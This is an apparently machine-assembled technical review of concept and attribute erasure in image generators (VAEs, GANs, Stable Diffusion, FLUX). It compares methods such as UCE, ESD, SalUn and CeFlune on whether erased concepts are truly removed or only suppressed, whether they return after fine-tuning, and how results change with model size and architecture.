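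For the digit 1, the AUC was 0.484 in the original model and 0.480 after UNO. For male faces, it was 0.502 and 0.503. There was almost nothing to detect even before unlearning, because the original models' losses on these training images were about the same as on the validation images, so a value near 0.5 after unlearning isn't evidence that the model has lost anything. Mandal and Gottwald claim only that unlearning didn't increase the privacy risk, and these figures support that for the digits.

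The result for faces may have a simpler cause. According to the paper, the face model was trained on 202,599 photographs, which is all of CelebA. If that is accurate, the 19,867 validation photographs were also training images, so the test compared one set of training images with another.

A second version of the test compared the classes directly, treating the retained Labradors as training images and the forgotten golden retrievers as unseen ones. In the altered diffusion transformers, the AUC was between 0.526 and 0.530, and the best possible threshold would have been right about 53% of the time. There is no matching figure for the original model, so it isn't clear whether unlearning changed anything.

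This version didn't work for the VAEs, because their loss differed greatly between classes even before unlearning. For example, a VAE might reconstruct a 1, which is just a vertical stroke, more accurately than an 8, whether or not it had trained on either image. A low loss would then reflect which digit the image shows rather than whether the image was in the training data.

Even a more sensitive membership test would be poorly suited to attributes, because a generator can learn what a fringe looks like without memorising any particular photograph of one.

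### Finding fringes with other latent vectors

When Moon and colleagues searched for latent vectors that bring fringes back, the share of faces with a fringe rose from 0.96% to 5.54% in the altered ProgGAN and from 3.54% to 14.28% in the original.

They correctly conclude that the altered model is more robust. But with the altered vectors it produced more fringes than the original model did with ordinary ones, so the attribute seems to have been partly suppressed rather than removed. They didn't run the test on a retraining baseline, so the extent of the suppression is hard to judge. The altered vectors also produced worse images, with FID rising from 24.0 to 38.4, and some of the detected fringes may have been artefacts.

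### Blocked guidance and lost knowledge

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure can work in a text-to-image model. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the picture towards the target, though the model could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards the target, but the model has become unlikely to draw it and produces something similar instead. If this applied to "blue eyes", avoidance should give the usual mix of eye colours, while destruction might give grey eyes almost every time.

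Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stronger versions of ESD replaced the target with varied pictures, similar to those the model generates without a prompt. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one alternative. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to produce more of the target, then moves the original weights the opposite way. These results fit the distinction between removing a target and avoiding it, although Lu and colleagues note that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

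In another test, the original model started a picture of the target and the altered model finished it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, first when the altered model worked from a prompt alone and then when it took over after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts.

| Method | Prompt only | Takes over after 5 steps | Takes over after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
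|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The seven methods look about equally successful when the prompt is the only input. With a head start of five steps, UCE completed the target in more than 40% of images, compared with 78% for the original model, while gradient ascent almost never did. The methods that left the least of the target also did the most damage elsewhere, so part of gradient ascent's success may come from a general loss of ability.

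A partly finished picture already contains some of the target's outline, so a model that had never learned the target might also complete some of these pictures. Lu and colleagues had no such model for comparison. The test would also be difficult to adapt to eye colour. The early steps set the large shapes, so the altered model would have to take over late enough for the iris to have a colour, and by then the picture would already show the colour the model was supposed to have lost.

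The distinction between avoidance and destruction isn't absolute. STEREO looked thorough after five steps but completed the target in 21% of images after ten. The task-vector model could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting. Other researchers have often recovered erased concepts, so Lu and colleagues recommend several kinds of test.

### Concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

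A suppressed concept can return without anyone trying to recover it. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the altered models on other subjects. After erasing golf balls, they trained the model on 50 images of each of ten subjects, including golf clubs, tennis balls, yoga mats and piano keyboards. None of the prompts mentioned golf balls, and a classifier screened out any images that showed one.

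The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports how often a classifier found the target in 100 images generated from prompts that named it. Before erasure, the rate was 98% for both golf balls and Van Gogh's style.

| Method | Golf balls after erasure | Golf balls after fine-tuning | Van Gogh after erasure | Van Gogh after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 54% | 8% | 44% |
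| SalUn | 0% | 46% | 15% | 70% |
| MACE | 0% | 15% | – | – |
| UCE | 1% | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| RECELER | 0% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| SPM | 29% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| Concept ablation | 63% | 96% | 96% | 94% |

This is better evidence of suppression than a relearning test that trains the model on images of the erased concept. If the screening worked, the new images contained no golf balls, so the model must have kept the information needed to draw them. The screening may have missed a few, but RECELER's 4% suggests that the images alone didn't teach a model much about golf balls. The evidence for Van Gogh's style is weaker, because the fine-tuning images came from related styles such as Impressionism and Fauvism, which could have taught the model something similar to his.

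UCE did well here but poorly at resisting a head start from the original model, so the two tests don't measure the same thing. One possible explanation is that UCE changes how the model processes the words "golf ball", and training on prompts without those words would do little to reverse that change. ESD-u spreads its changes over many weights that also help to draw golf clubs and tennis balls, and further training on those subjects may overwrite the changes. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

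*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that a diffusion model can relearn a forgotten concept when it is trained further. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026), a paper on erasure, still lists such relearning as a practical threat.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a separate paper, examined the internal features of unlearned models that end in a classifier. Many methods appeared successful mainly because the features in the last layer no longer lined up with the classifier. This resembles setting w to zero in the simplified generator, which changes only the final connection and leaves the earlier layers intact. A comparable test for a face generator would check whether a new classifier can predict from the internal activations which faces had a fringe before the removal.

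None of these studies fine-tuned a model after removing a hairstyle or an eye colour. If removed attributes behave like removed golf balls, a company that removes "blue eyes" and later trains the model on portraits of brown-eyed people could accidentally restore blue eyes.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough if users can't alter the model. Users of a hosted service typically send only a prompt. They can't retrain the weights, choose the latent vectors or supply a half-finished image, so they can't carry out most of the tests above. The provider needs to know how often the attribute appears across a wide range of prompts, which the target ratio measures.

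Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough for some legal purposes, depending on the law and possibly on whether the unwanted material appears only when someone uses the model in an unusual, hostile way. A hosted service can also filter its outputs, since its users can't switch the filter off. But a filter that blocks fringes has to recognise them, so the system still contains information about fringes even if the generator no longer does.

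This argument holds only if the model doesn't change after the provider tests it. Providers often train their models further to add subjects or improve quality, and the golf ball results suggest that such training can undo a removal. The provider would need to remeasure the target ratio after every update and repeat the removal if the attribute had returned.

Image-editing tools can also give users more control than a prompt does. Some add noise to an uploaded photograph and let the model denoise it, much as the altered model in Lu and colleagues' test finished pictures that the original model had started. If a user uploads a portrait of someone with blue eyes and asks for a new background, the edited picture might still have blue eyes, so the provider would have to test the editing tool separately.

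## Do results on small models hold on larger ones?

Most of the generators used to test attribute removal are small by current standards, such as a VAE with 8.7 million weights or a GAN from 2017. Some methods get weaker on larger models, while others work as well or better, so results from small models are an unreliable guide for choosing a method. No published experiment seems to vary only the number of weights in a face generator while removing the same attribute. The available comparisons use digits, objects, artistic styles, nudity and, in one case, male faces.

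### What "small" can mean

An experiment can be small in several ways, and each could affect a removal differently.

| What is small | Example | What might change at a larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | A VAE with 0.6 million weights | Whether different features depend on the same weights |
| Resolution | Faces at 64 × 64 pixels | Whether the model can draw the attribute at all |
| Variety of the training images | Faces only | How many other things a removal can damage |
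| Number of targets | One attribute | Whether several removals interfere with each other |
| Number of samples | 20 marked images, or 128 test images | How much the result depends on chance |

Most comparisons between small and large models change several factors at once. Moving from a face GAN to Stable Diffusion, for example, means more weights, a higher resolution, a wider range of subjects and a text prompt, so any of these could explain a different result.

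The evidence on more varied training images comes from classifiers. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that several unlearning methods worked well on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, but much less well on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. In *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, most methods that could remove a class from CIFAR-10 failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

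Removing more targets from the same model also causes problems. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) removed growing numbers of object classes from a text-to-image model. Models edited with UCE and its successor RECE eventually stopped producing usable images, and the other existing methods removed less as the number of targets grew. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) introduces CeFlune, a method that changes only the layers that respond most distinctively to the target. When CeFlune removed each of five targets from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an average of 96.2% of images no longer showed the target. When it removed all five from the same copy, the average was 83.9%, and the figure for nudity fell from 94% to 65%. A developer who wants to remove blue eyes, beards and fringes from one model should therefore test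 the three removals together.

Having few example images may be less of an obstacle. Mandal and Gottwald replaced golden retrievers with Labradors using 13 Labrador photographs instead of 1,300. The replacement still worked, but the generated Labradors looked more alike.

### The same methods on three models

Mandal and Gottwald also compared removal methods on three generators, the largest of which has about 1,070 times as many weights as the smallest.

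| | Digits | Faces | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | MNIST | CelebA | ImageNet |
| Generator | VAE | VAE | Diffusion transformer |
| Weights | 0.6 million | 8.7 million | 675 million |
| Resolution | 28 × 28 | 64 × 64 | 256 × 256 |
| Target | Digit 1 | Male faces | Golden retrievers |
| Highest share of the target allowed | 2% | 2% | 18% |

They measured how long each method took to bring the target below the allowed share, averaged over ten runs.

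| Method | Digits | Faces | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO-S | 0.041 s | 0.283 s | 6.5 s |
| UNO | 0.055 s | 0.527 s | 6.4 s |
| Latent direction | 0.065 s | 7.8 s | – |
| Gradient surgery | 1.0 s | Goal not reached | 7.6 s |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | – | – | 6.6 s |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | – | – | 2.0 s |

UNO-S was the fastest method on digits and faces, but ESD-u with η = 3 was the fastest on dogs. The latent-direction method was nearly as fast as UNO on digits but took 15 times as long on faces. Gradient surgery met the goal on digits and dogs but not on faces.

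The winner changed partly because ESD-u ran only on the largest model. Among the three methods that ran on every model, gradient surgery was always the slowest, but its disadvantage shrank. UNO was 18 times as fast as gradient surgery on digits but only 1.2 times as fast on dogs, and over ten runs the gap on dogs could be chance.

Dividing these times by the time per training step gives the number of steps each method needed. UNO needed about three steps on every model. Gradient surgery needed about 140 on digits and 11 on dogs, and on faces it did not reach the goal in the 659 steps allowed. It needed the fewest steps on the dog model, which is the largest, and this is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were harder to change.

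The differences between methods were probably smaller because the task with dogs was easier. The diffusion transformer takes a class label as input, and Mandal and Gottwald only had to replace one labelled class with another. They trained on pictures of just those two classes, and they suggest that this simpler setup explains the smaller differences. Removing glasses from an unconditional face generator with 675 million weights would be a very different task, because that model takes no label to identify which faces to change.

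The goals also differed in difficulty. The original face model produced about 29% male faces, so reaching 2% required a 93% reduction. The share of dogs had to fall from about 100% to 18%, an 82% reduction. The limit for dogs was higher because the ImageNet classifier was less accurate. Gradient surgery reduced male faces to about 4%, an 86% reduction, so it would have succeeded on faces if the goal had been the 82% reduction required for dogs.

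Mandal and Gottwald describe the images after UNO, UNO-S and gradient surgery as indistinguishable in quality from the originals. For faces this means little, because the original model already had an FID of 166.3, and images that poor have little fine detail to lose. The successful removals raised FID to between 173 and 177. On ImageNet, FID stayed close to the original 12.7. Images of other classes still showed the right class, but they changed more than the retained faces had.

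Computing time was more predictable than the results. UNO's time per training image rose about 1,100-fold from the digit model to the diffusion transformer, roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A small test can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how long one training step will take on a larger model, but it can't predict how many steps a harder task will need.

### When a small model makes a method look worse

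A method can also fail on a small model and work on a larger one. *Forgetting or Suppressing*, a student project by Alyaqoub and Belfki at Northeastern University, applied ESD to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to two reduced versions called "small" and "mini". Removing "car" with ESD-u left the full model able to produce proper images, but the reduced versions could no longer draw anything recognisable, even planes or fish. Removing nudity with ESD-u had a similar effect. ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, removed Van Gogh's style from the reduced versions, which could still produce proper images.

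Someone who had tested only the reduced versions would have rejected ESD-u, although it worked on the full model. But the evidence is limited because the students judged the images by eye and tested only a few concepts. They also used ESD-u for cars and nudity but ESD-x for a style, so ESD-x might have done better because its target was easier. They don't report trying a lower learning rate, which might have prevented the collapse.

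In the tests by Panda and colleagues, ESD also badly damaged the small face model, as did SalUn. Those versions had no retained images to train on, so it is hard to say whether the model's size caused the damage.

A reduced model may also be more fragile than one designed to be small. Pruning, one way to reduce a model, deletes part of a trained network, and developers then train the rest further to restore image quality. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) found that restoring quality and removing a concept at the same time worked better than doing one after the other. Results on a pruned generator may therefore depend on how developers retrained it as well as on how many weights remain.

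### How many pixels an iris gets

For eye colour, resolution may matter more than the number of weights. An adult iris is about 12 mm wide and the pupils are about 63 mm apart, so the width of an iris is about 19% of the distance between the pupils. The estimates below assume that the pupils are about 38 pixels apart in CelebA's aligned photographs, which are 178 pixels wide, and that an FFHQ portrait is about four times as wide as the distance between the pupils.

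| Image | Width | Distance between pupils | Width of an iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, aligned photograph | 178 | 38 | 7 |
| CelebA, reduced for the face VAE | 64 | 14 | 2.6 |
| FFHQ portrait | 1,024 | 256 | 49 |
| Compressed grid for a 1,024-pixel portrait | 128 | 32 | 6 |
| Compressed grid for a 512-pixel portrait | 64 | 16 | 3 |

The pupil distances are approximate, but an error of 10% would still put the iris between 2.3 and 2.9 pixels wide in the 64 × 64 images. An iris covers about five pixels, including the pupil and any part hidden by the eyelids, so both irises together make up about 0.3% of the picture. The face VAE learns by reducing the squared error over all the pixels, and getting every eye colour wrong would add very little to that error. The model may therefore never have learned to draw blue eyes reliably, which would leave little for an experiment to remove.

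Other attributes are large enough to test at this resolution. A fringe can be about 25 pixels wide and a dark lens about ten, but a glasses frame 4 mm thick would be less than one pixel thick. At this size a lens is mostly a dark patch near the eye, which may be why the face VAE sometimes left dark skin where dark glasses had been.

The last two rows of the table apply to text-to-image systems that shrink the picture to a grid one-eighth as wide and high before denoising it. In a 512-pixel portrait, an iris is about three grid positions wide, nearly the same as its width in pixels in the small face VAE. Each position holds several numbers that describe a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so it can carry much more detail than a single pixel. But if the face is a quarter as wide, as it might be in a full-length portrait, the iris is narrower than one position. Changing it without affecting the eyelid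 could then be difficult, however many weights the model has.

### Do features share weights in small models?

Alyaqoub and Belfki suggest that a small model has to use the same weights for several features, so removing one feature damages the others. If they are right, removing a feature should do less damage to the others as models grow.

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tested a similar question on image classifiers by changing only their width, which sets how many weights each layer has. They trained networks at up to 21 widths and tried five unlearning methods, adjusting each method's settings separately for every width. When the goal was to make the classifier stop giving certain training images their original labels, wide networks usually did better, with a reasonable loss of accuracy on other images.

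The same study also measured how far the effects of unlearning spread. For each network, it compared the classifier's answers before and after unlearning at 2,500 points on each of 300 flat slices through the space of possible images. Each slice passed through at least one forgotten image. In wide networks, the answers usually changed near the forgotten images and stayed the same elsewhere. This supports the explanation that small models share weights between features, at least for classifiers.

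Being able to make local changes may not help a large model remove attributes. Alon and Dar removed between 200 and 1,000 specific images, so they wanted a local change. To remove glasses, a generator has to change every face that would have had them, including faces unlike any in the forget set. A large model might be better at forgetting the faces in that set but still draw glasses on others.

One of the five methods trained only on retained images, and in wide networks it failed to change the labels of the images to be forgotten. Those networks had memorised nearly all their training images, so further training on the retained ones left the old labels in place. Fine-tuning on retained images worked best in Panda and colleagues' test on faces, but the failure in wide networks is a reason to check whether it still works on a larger generator.

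Gradient-based unlearning could also fail on very large models. If a model fits every training example perfectly, the loss on those examples has no gradient, so these methods have no direction in which to change the weights. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, argue that this makes earlier gradient-based methods ineffective. *MUBox* also found gradients close to zero when several such methods failed. But a diffusion model can't predict random noise perfectly, so its gradients on the forget set probably don't vanish in the same way.

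Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence about model size in *T2VUnlearning*. They removed nudity from two versions of the video generator CogVideoX, one with 2 billion weights and one with 5 billion. Their method trains the model to steer away from the target, as ESD does, but uses longer and more varied prompts.

| Prompts | 2 billion weights: before | After | 5 billion weights: before | After |
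|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions | 57.1% | 19.7% | 61.8% | 16.5% |
| Short, stylised prompts | 30.3% | 7.0% | 42.5% | 2.7% |

Each figure is the share of video frames in which a detector found nudity. The larger model showed more nudity before the removal and less afterwards, so its size didn't make nudity harder to remove. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on other subjects only in a different model, HunyuanVideo, so it isn't clear whether the removal also did less damage in the larger CogVideoX than in the smaller one.

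### Do larger models have more ways to draw an attribute?

Larger models might resist removal because they store the same information in more places. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) uses this idea to explain why UCE and similar calculations work less well on Stable Diffusion XL than on version 1.5. The key and value matrices that process the prompt have 19 million weights in version 1.5 and 340 million in XL. If information about a concept is spread across those matrices, a small change to each may not remove it.

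Their method, SPACE, modifies UCE to set most of these weights to zero, so that fewer weights hold the remaining information. Before any attempt to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, CLIP recognised it in 100% of images. It still recognised the style in 86% after UCE and 72% after SPACE.

In Novello and Tonello's results for nudity, scale has a smaller effect than their explanation suggests. The table gives the reduction in images with detected nudity, calculated from their results on the same set of 142 prompts.

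| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| RECE | 74% | 62% |
| SAFREE | 74% | 64% |
| UCE | 41% | 39% |
| SPEED | 28% | 16% |

UCE did about equally well on both models. RECE and SPEED, which also recalculate cross-attention weights, removed about 12 percentage points less on the larger model. SAFREE's removal rate fell by almost as much, even though it adjusts the prompt's word vectors and changes no weights. The spread of information across the cross-attention weights therefore can't fully explain these differences. With so few prompts, much of the variation could also be due to chance.

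SPACE also removed more nudity than UCE from the smaller model, so setting weights to zero helps there too. Novello and Tonello report results for Van Gogh's style only on Stable Diffusion XL, so we can't tell from them how much the larger size mattered. UCE was already weak at removing that style from a smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a classifier in the CeFlune paper's tests still found it in 56.5% of images.

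CeFlune's results show no steady trend with size either. After removal, the average share of images without the target was 97% for both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, 93% for FLUX, 77% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 75% for Stable Diffusion XL. Version 2 has about as many weights in its denoising network as version 1.4, so the 20-point drop between them must have another cause, such as the different text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also differ from the older models in architecture, so these results can't isolate the effect of size.

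A text-to-image model can draw blue eyes even when the prompt doesn't mention them. A small face VAE has no prompt and only one decoder, so a removal method that blocks every way it can produce blue eyes may miss several in a text-to-image model. This difference comes from the variety of training images and the use of text, and a face VAE with ten times as many weights would still have no prompt.

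### Would finer features make removal easier?

Mandal and Gottwald conjecture that a larger model would remove dark glasses without darkening the skin. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and "larger" could mean more pixels or more weights. Extra weights can't recover a glasses frame that has disappeared from the training pictures at 64 × 64 pixels, and a model with few weights might draw the frame poorly even if it is visible at 256 × 256.

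To separate the effects of image resolution and network size, researchers would need to train four face generators on the same photographs, with a small and a large network at each of two resolutions. If higher resolution alone stopped the darkening, the cause would be missing detail in the images. If only the larger networks stopped it, the small network's capacity would be the more likely cause.

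Finer detail could also make an incomplete removal easier to see. A faint mark left by a pair of glasses might be too blurred to notice at 64 × 64 pixels but obvious at 1,024. The same method could appear to work on the small model and fail on the larger one, even if it removed the same proportion of the attribute from both.

### What a missing baseline hides

Researchers rarely retrain large generators without the target, so they can't tell how much of it should remain after removal. After researchers applied SPACE to Van Gogh's style, CLIP still classified 72% of the images as his. A model trained without his paintings might also produce some images that CLIP classifies as Van Gogh's, because it has learned from painters with similar styles, so not all of the 72% is necessarily a failure of SPACE. Without that model for comparison, nobody knows whether the right figure is 5% or 50%.

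Even a single retrained model can mislead, because two training runs on the same images can give different results. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore retrains ten small classifiers without the target class and uses the range of their results as the standard. It leaves large models to future work. Without such baselines, a good removal on a large model can look incomplete, or remaining information can go unnoticed, though the removal itself is no harder.

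### What small models are useful for

The clearest advantage of small models is that they are easier to retrain. Alon and Dar retrained 291 networks without the forgotten images and carried out 64,656 unlearning runs. This let them adjust the methods for each network width and repeat each experiment with three random seeds. Researchers studying one large generator could rarely retrain it even ten times.

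Small models also let researchers control the training data. For example, a researcher could study why people look younger when a generator removes their glasses by making three sets of faces. In these sets, 50%, 65% and 80% of the people with glasses would be old, while 35% of those without would be old in every set. The researcher could then train ten small generators on each set, remove the glasses and compare faces made from the same latent vectors. If the association between age and glasses causes the change in apparent age, that change should grow from the first set to the third. Including 30 retraining baselines, this would take 60 training runs, which is feasible at 64 × 64 pixels.

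Results about a cause like this are more likely to hold in larger models than figures for a particular method. For example, if the marked images link glasses with age, the latent direction for glasses will probably include age in a large GAN too. But the best learning rate, the number of steps and the share of glasses that remain all depend on the model. A small model can also pass a privacy test only because it never memorised its training images, as happened with some of Alon and Dar's narrow networks.

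Testing the effect of model size requires holding everything else constant. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 language models of different sizes on the same data. It reports finding no earlier systematic study of model size and unlearning, although Alon and Dar had varied width in classifiers. A similar study of faces could train one kind of generator at several widths, remove the same attribute from each and retrain each without it. For eye colour, the images would need to be at least 256 pixels wide, making each iris about 12 pixels across in a portrait framed like those in FFHQ.

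## Do methods built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 work on newer generators?

Some erasure methods still work on newer text-to-image models once adapted, but a good result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't show which methods will. In one comparison, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) removed most of its targets from version 1.4 and almost nothing from Stable Diffusion 3. The measured results all concern objects, artistic styles, fictional characters and nudity, so they are only indirect evidence about hair or eye colour.

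### Why a 2022 model is still the usual test

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in August 2022. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, who developed the double-projections method, describe this model as the one earlier erasure studies used most. They tested on it, with the same ten objects as those studies, so that readers could compare the results. Each new paper has the same reason to use it. Many earlier researchers have also published their altered copies of the model, so later researchers don't have to repeat the removals.

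*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, the paper that introduced CeFlune, lists 22 earlier methods and the models for which each has a published test or official code. Nineteen cover version 1 of Stable Diffusion, five cover FLUX and one covers Stable Diffusion 3. Researchers still use version 1 for newer methods. For example, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) compare their results with version 1.4 in *GrOCE*, which deletes words related to the target from the prompt before the model receives it.

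Hardware also limits which generators researchers can test. Removing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about 5 GB of graphics memory with UCE and 9 GB with CeFlune, which an ordinary gaming card can provide. FLUX is much larger. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested only one version of FLUX and no older model because their computing resources were limited.

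The table gives the approximate size of each model's denoising network, without the text encoders.

| Model | Weights | Network | Generation method | Text encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.9 billion | U-Net | Diffusion | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.9 billion | U-Net | Diffusion | A larger CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2.6 billion | U-Net | Diffusion | Two CLIP encoders |
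| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 billion | Transformer | Flow matching | Two CLIP encoders and T5 |
| FLUX.1 | 12 billion | Transformer | Flow matching | CLIP and T5 |

Open models released in 2025 are even larger. Qwen-Image has 20 billion weights and FLUX.2 has 32 billion, but none of the studies in this section tested either.

### What changed in the design

A U-Net shrinks the picture in stages, then enlarges it, and reads the prompt through separate cross-attention layers. The newer transformers cut the compressed picture into patches and process them in one sequence with the words. Words and patches attend to each other, so the vectors for the words change from layer to layer as the picture forms.

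Flow matching changes what the network predicts. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, describe the usual version, which mixes the clean picture x with random noise ε along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε

The network learns to predict the velocity, u = ε − x, which points from the picture to the noise. Suppose a clean pixel is 0.2, the noise is 1.0 and t is 0.5. The noisy pixel is then 0.6 and the velocity is 0.8. Subtracting half the velocity from 0.6 recovers the clean value of 0.2.

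T5, the added text encoder, is a language model trained only on text, whereas CLIP was trained on captioned pictures. In FLUX, T5 supplies a vector for each piece of the prompt, and CLIP supplies a single vector summarising the whole prompt. If a method removes "blue eyes" only from CLIP, the phrase can still affect the picture through T5.

### Which steps no longer fit

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX tests because it works on predicted noise and FLUX predicts velocities. This isn't a real obstacle. At any noisy picture, ε = x_t + (1 − t)u, so the noise can be calculated from the velocity. Putting this into ESD's formula gives the same formula for velocities:

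u_new(x_t, c) = u_old(x_t) − η [u_old(x_t, c) − u_old(x_t)]

Several other groups have run ESD on flow-matching models. On FLUX, developers can't choose between training the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) and training the other layers (ESD-u), because FLUX doesn't divide its layers this way. Some of its blocks have separate weights for words and image patches, so a developer could train only the word weights in those blocks, but the remaining blocks use the same weights for both.

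UCE loses more on newer generators because its formula needs a fixed vector for the target phrase. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text encoder sends the same vector to all 32 key and value matrices. In a joint transformer, the vector for "blue eyes" has already mixed with the picture by the second block. It then varies with the starting noise and how far generation has progressed, so there is no single vector to put into the formula.

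The calculation still works wherever the words have a fixed vector. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues applied it to the embedding layers of FLUX's text encoders, where the text enters. UCE then reduced recognition of the ten objects from 90.6% to 23.9%, compared with 85.9% to 7.8% on version 1.4. On FLUX, five objects disappeared completely, but the classifier still recognised gas pumps in 73% of images and golf balls in 76%. Double projections reduced recognition to 1.0% on FLUX and 0.8% on version 1.4.

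Both methods did less damage on FLUX. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.2 points with UCE and 0.6 with double projections, compared with 6.7 and 2.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues expected an improvement, because editing the embedding layers avoids the positional information that interferes with the calculation in the older model.

### The same methods on versions 1.4 and 3

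The CeFlune paper reports results for seven methods on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3. The table shows the share of images in which a detector didn't find the target, averaged over six targets. The last two columns show CLIP scores for how well images generated from 200 ordinary captions matched those captions. Higher is better, and scores near 15 mean that the images have little to do with the captions.

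| Method | Target absent, 1.4 | Target absent, 3 | Caption match, 1.4 | Caption match, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2% | 31.4% | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| UCE | 68.7% | 35.1% | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| SLD, strong setting | 88.6% | 66.7% | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| SalUn | 86.7% | 92.8% | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| SLD, maximum setting | 91.8% | 93.4% | 24.4 | 24.8 |
| ESD | 86.0% | 95.8% | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.2% | 97.8% | 25.6 | 15.2 |
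| CeFlune | 96.8% | 96.8% | 24.6 | 24.8 |

On version 3, UCE did not remove the target, and ConceptPrune, which sets selected weights to zero, ruined the model. ConceptPrune had been among the least damaging methods on version 1.4, so testing it only there would not have revealed the problem. SalUn worked well on version 3, although it seemed unsuitable for face generators that take no prompt.

ESD's result depends on the target. When it removed nudity from version 3, 85% of images no longer showed any and the caption score didn't change. When it removed Van Gogh's style, the caption score fell to 14.5. CeFlune's developers adapted ESD, UCE, SalUn and ConceptPrune to version 3 themselves, and better settings or different layers might have improved the weak results. UCE succeeded with half the objects on FLUX, which suggests that it failed almost completely on version 3 partly because of where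 the edit was made.

### Methods designed for newer models

EraseAnything, published in 2025, was one of the first methods designed for FLUX. It trains LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights, while restricting attention between the image and the target word. It also uses a contrastive loss, which compares the target with other concepts and is meant to preserve them. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that on FLUX, EraseAnything reduced recognition of 12 objects from 88.3% to 28.8%, while ESD reduced it slightly further, to 26.3%.

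EraseAnything did not transfer well to Stable Diffusion 3, the other flow-matching model. After the removal, the target was absent from 61.5% of images on average, and tench appeared more often than before. A method built for one new model can therefore fail on another with a similar design.

*Minimalist Concept Erasure* compares only finished pictures instead of the prediction at each step. Its loss has two parts:

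L = ‖F_new(ε, target) − F_old(ε, empty)‖² + β ‖F_new(ε, other) − F_old(ε, other)‖²

F stands for the whole process that turns the starting noise ε into a picture. The first part trains the model to respond to the target prompt as the original responded to an empty one, and the second keeps its other pictures the same. The method uses about 20 prompts to learn which neurons to switch off, and doesn't adjust the weights. As with ESD, the empty prompt is an awkward replacement for "blue eyes". A developer could probably use "brown eyes" instead, but the paper doesn't test this.

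Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested the method on a fast version of FLUX that generates a picture in a few steps. Detection of five fictional characters fell from 100% to 10%. Detection of guns, knives and drugs fell only to 43%, compared with 78% for ESD. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the small size of these objects. This suggests that eye colour may also be hard to remove, since an iris is usually even smaller.

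### Editing only the CLIP encoder

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduces HiRM, a method that trains only the first block of the CLIP text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. The loss applies to the output of the last block, where the meaning of the whole phrase is clearer. Training moves the target concept's vectors in that output towards random vectors or those of a broader term, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

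They changed the first block because earlier research had traced visual properties to it. Applying the loss to that block as well removed more nudity but badly damaged other pictures, probably because the early vectors describe parts that many phrases share. For "blue eyes", those parts would include "blue" and "eyes" separately, so a loss on the last block seems better suited to removing the combination.

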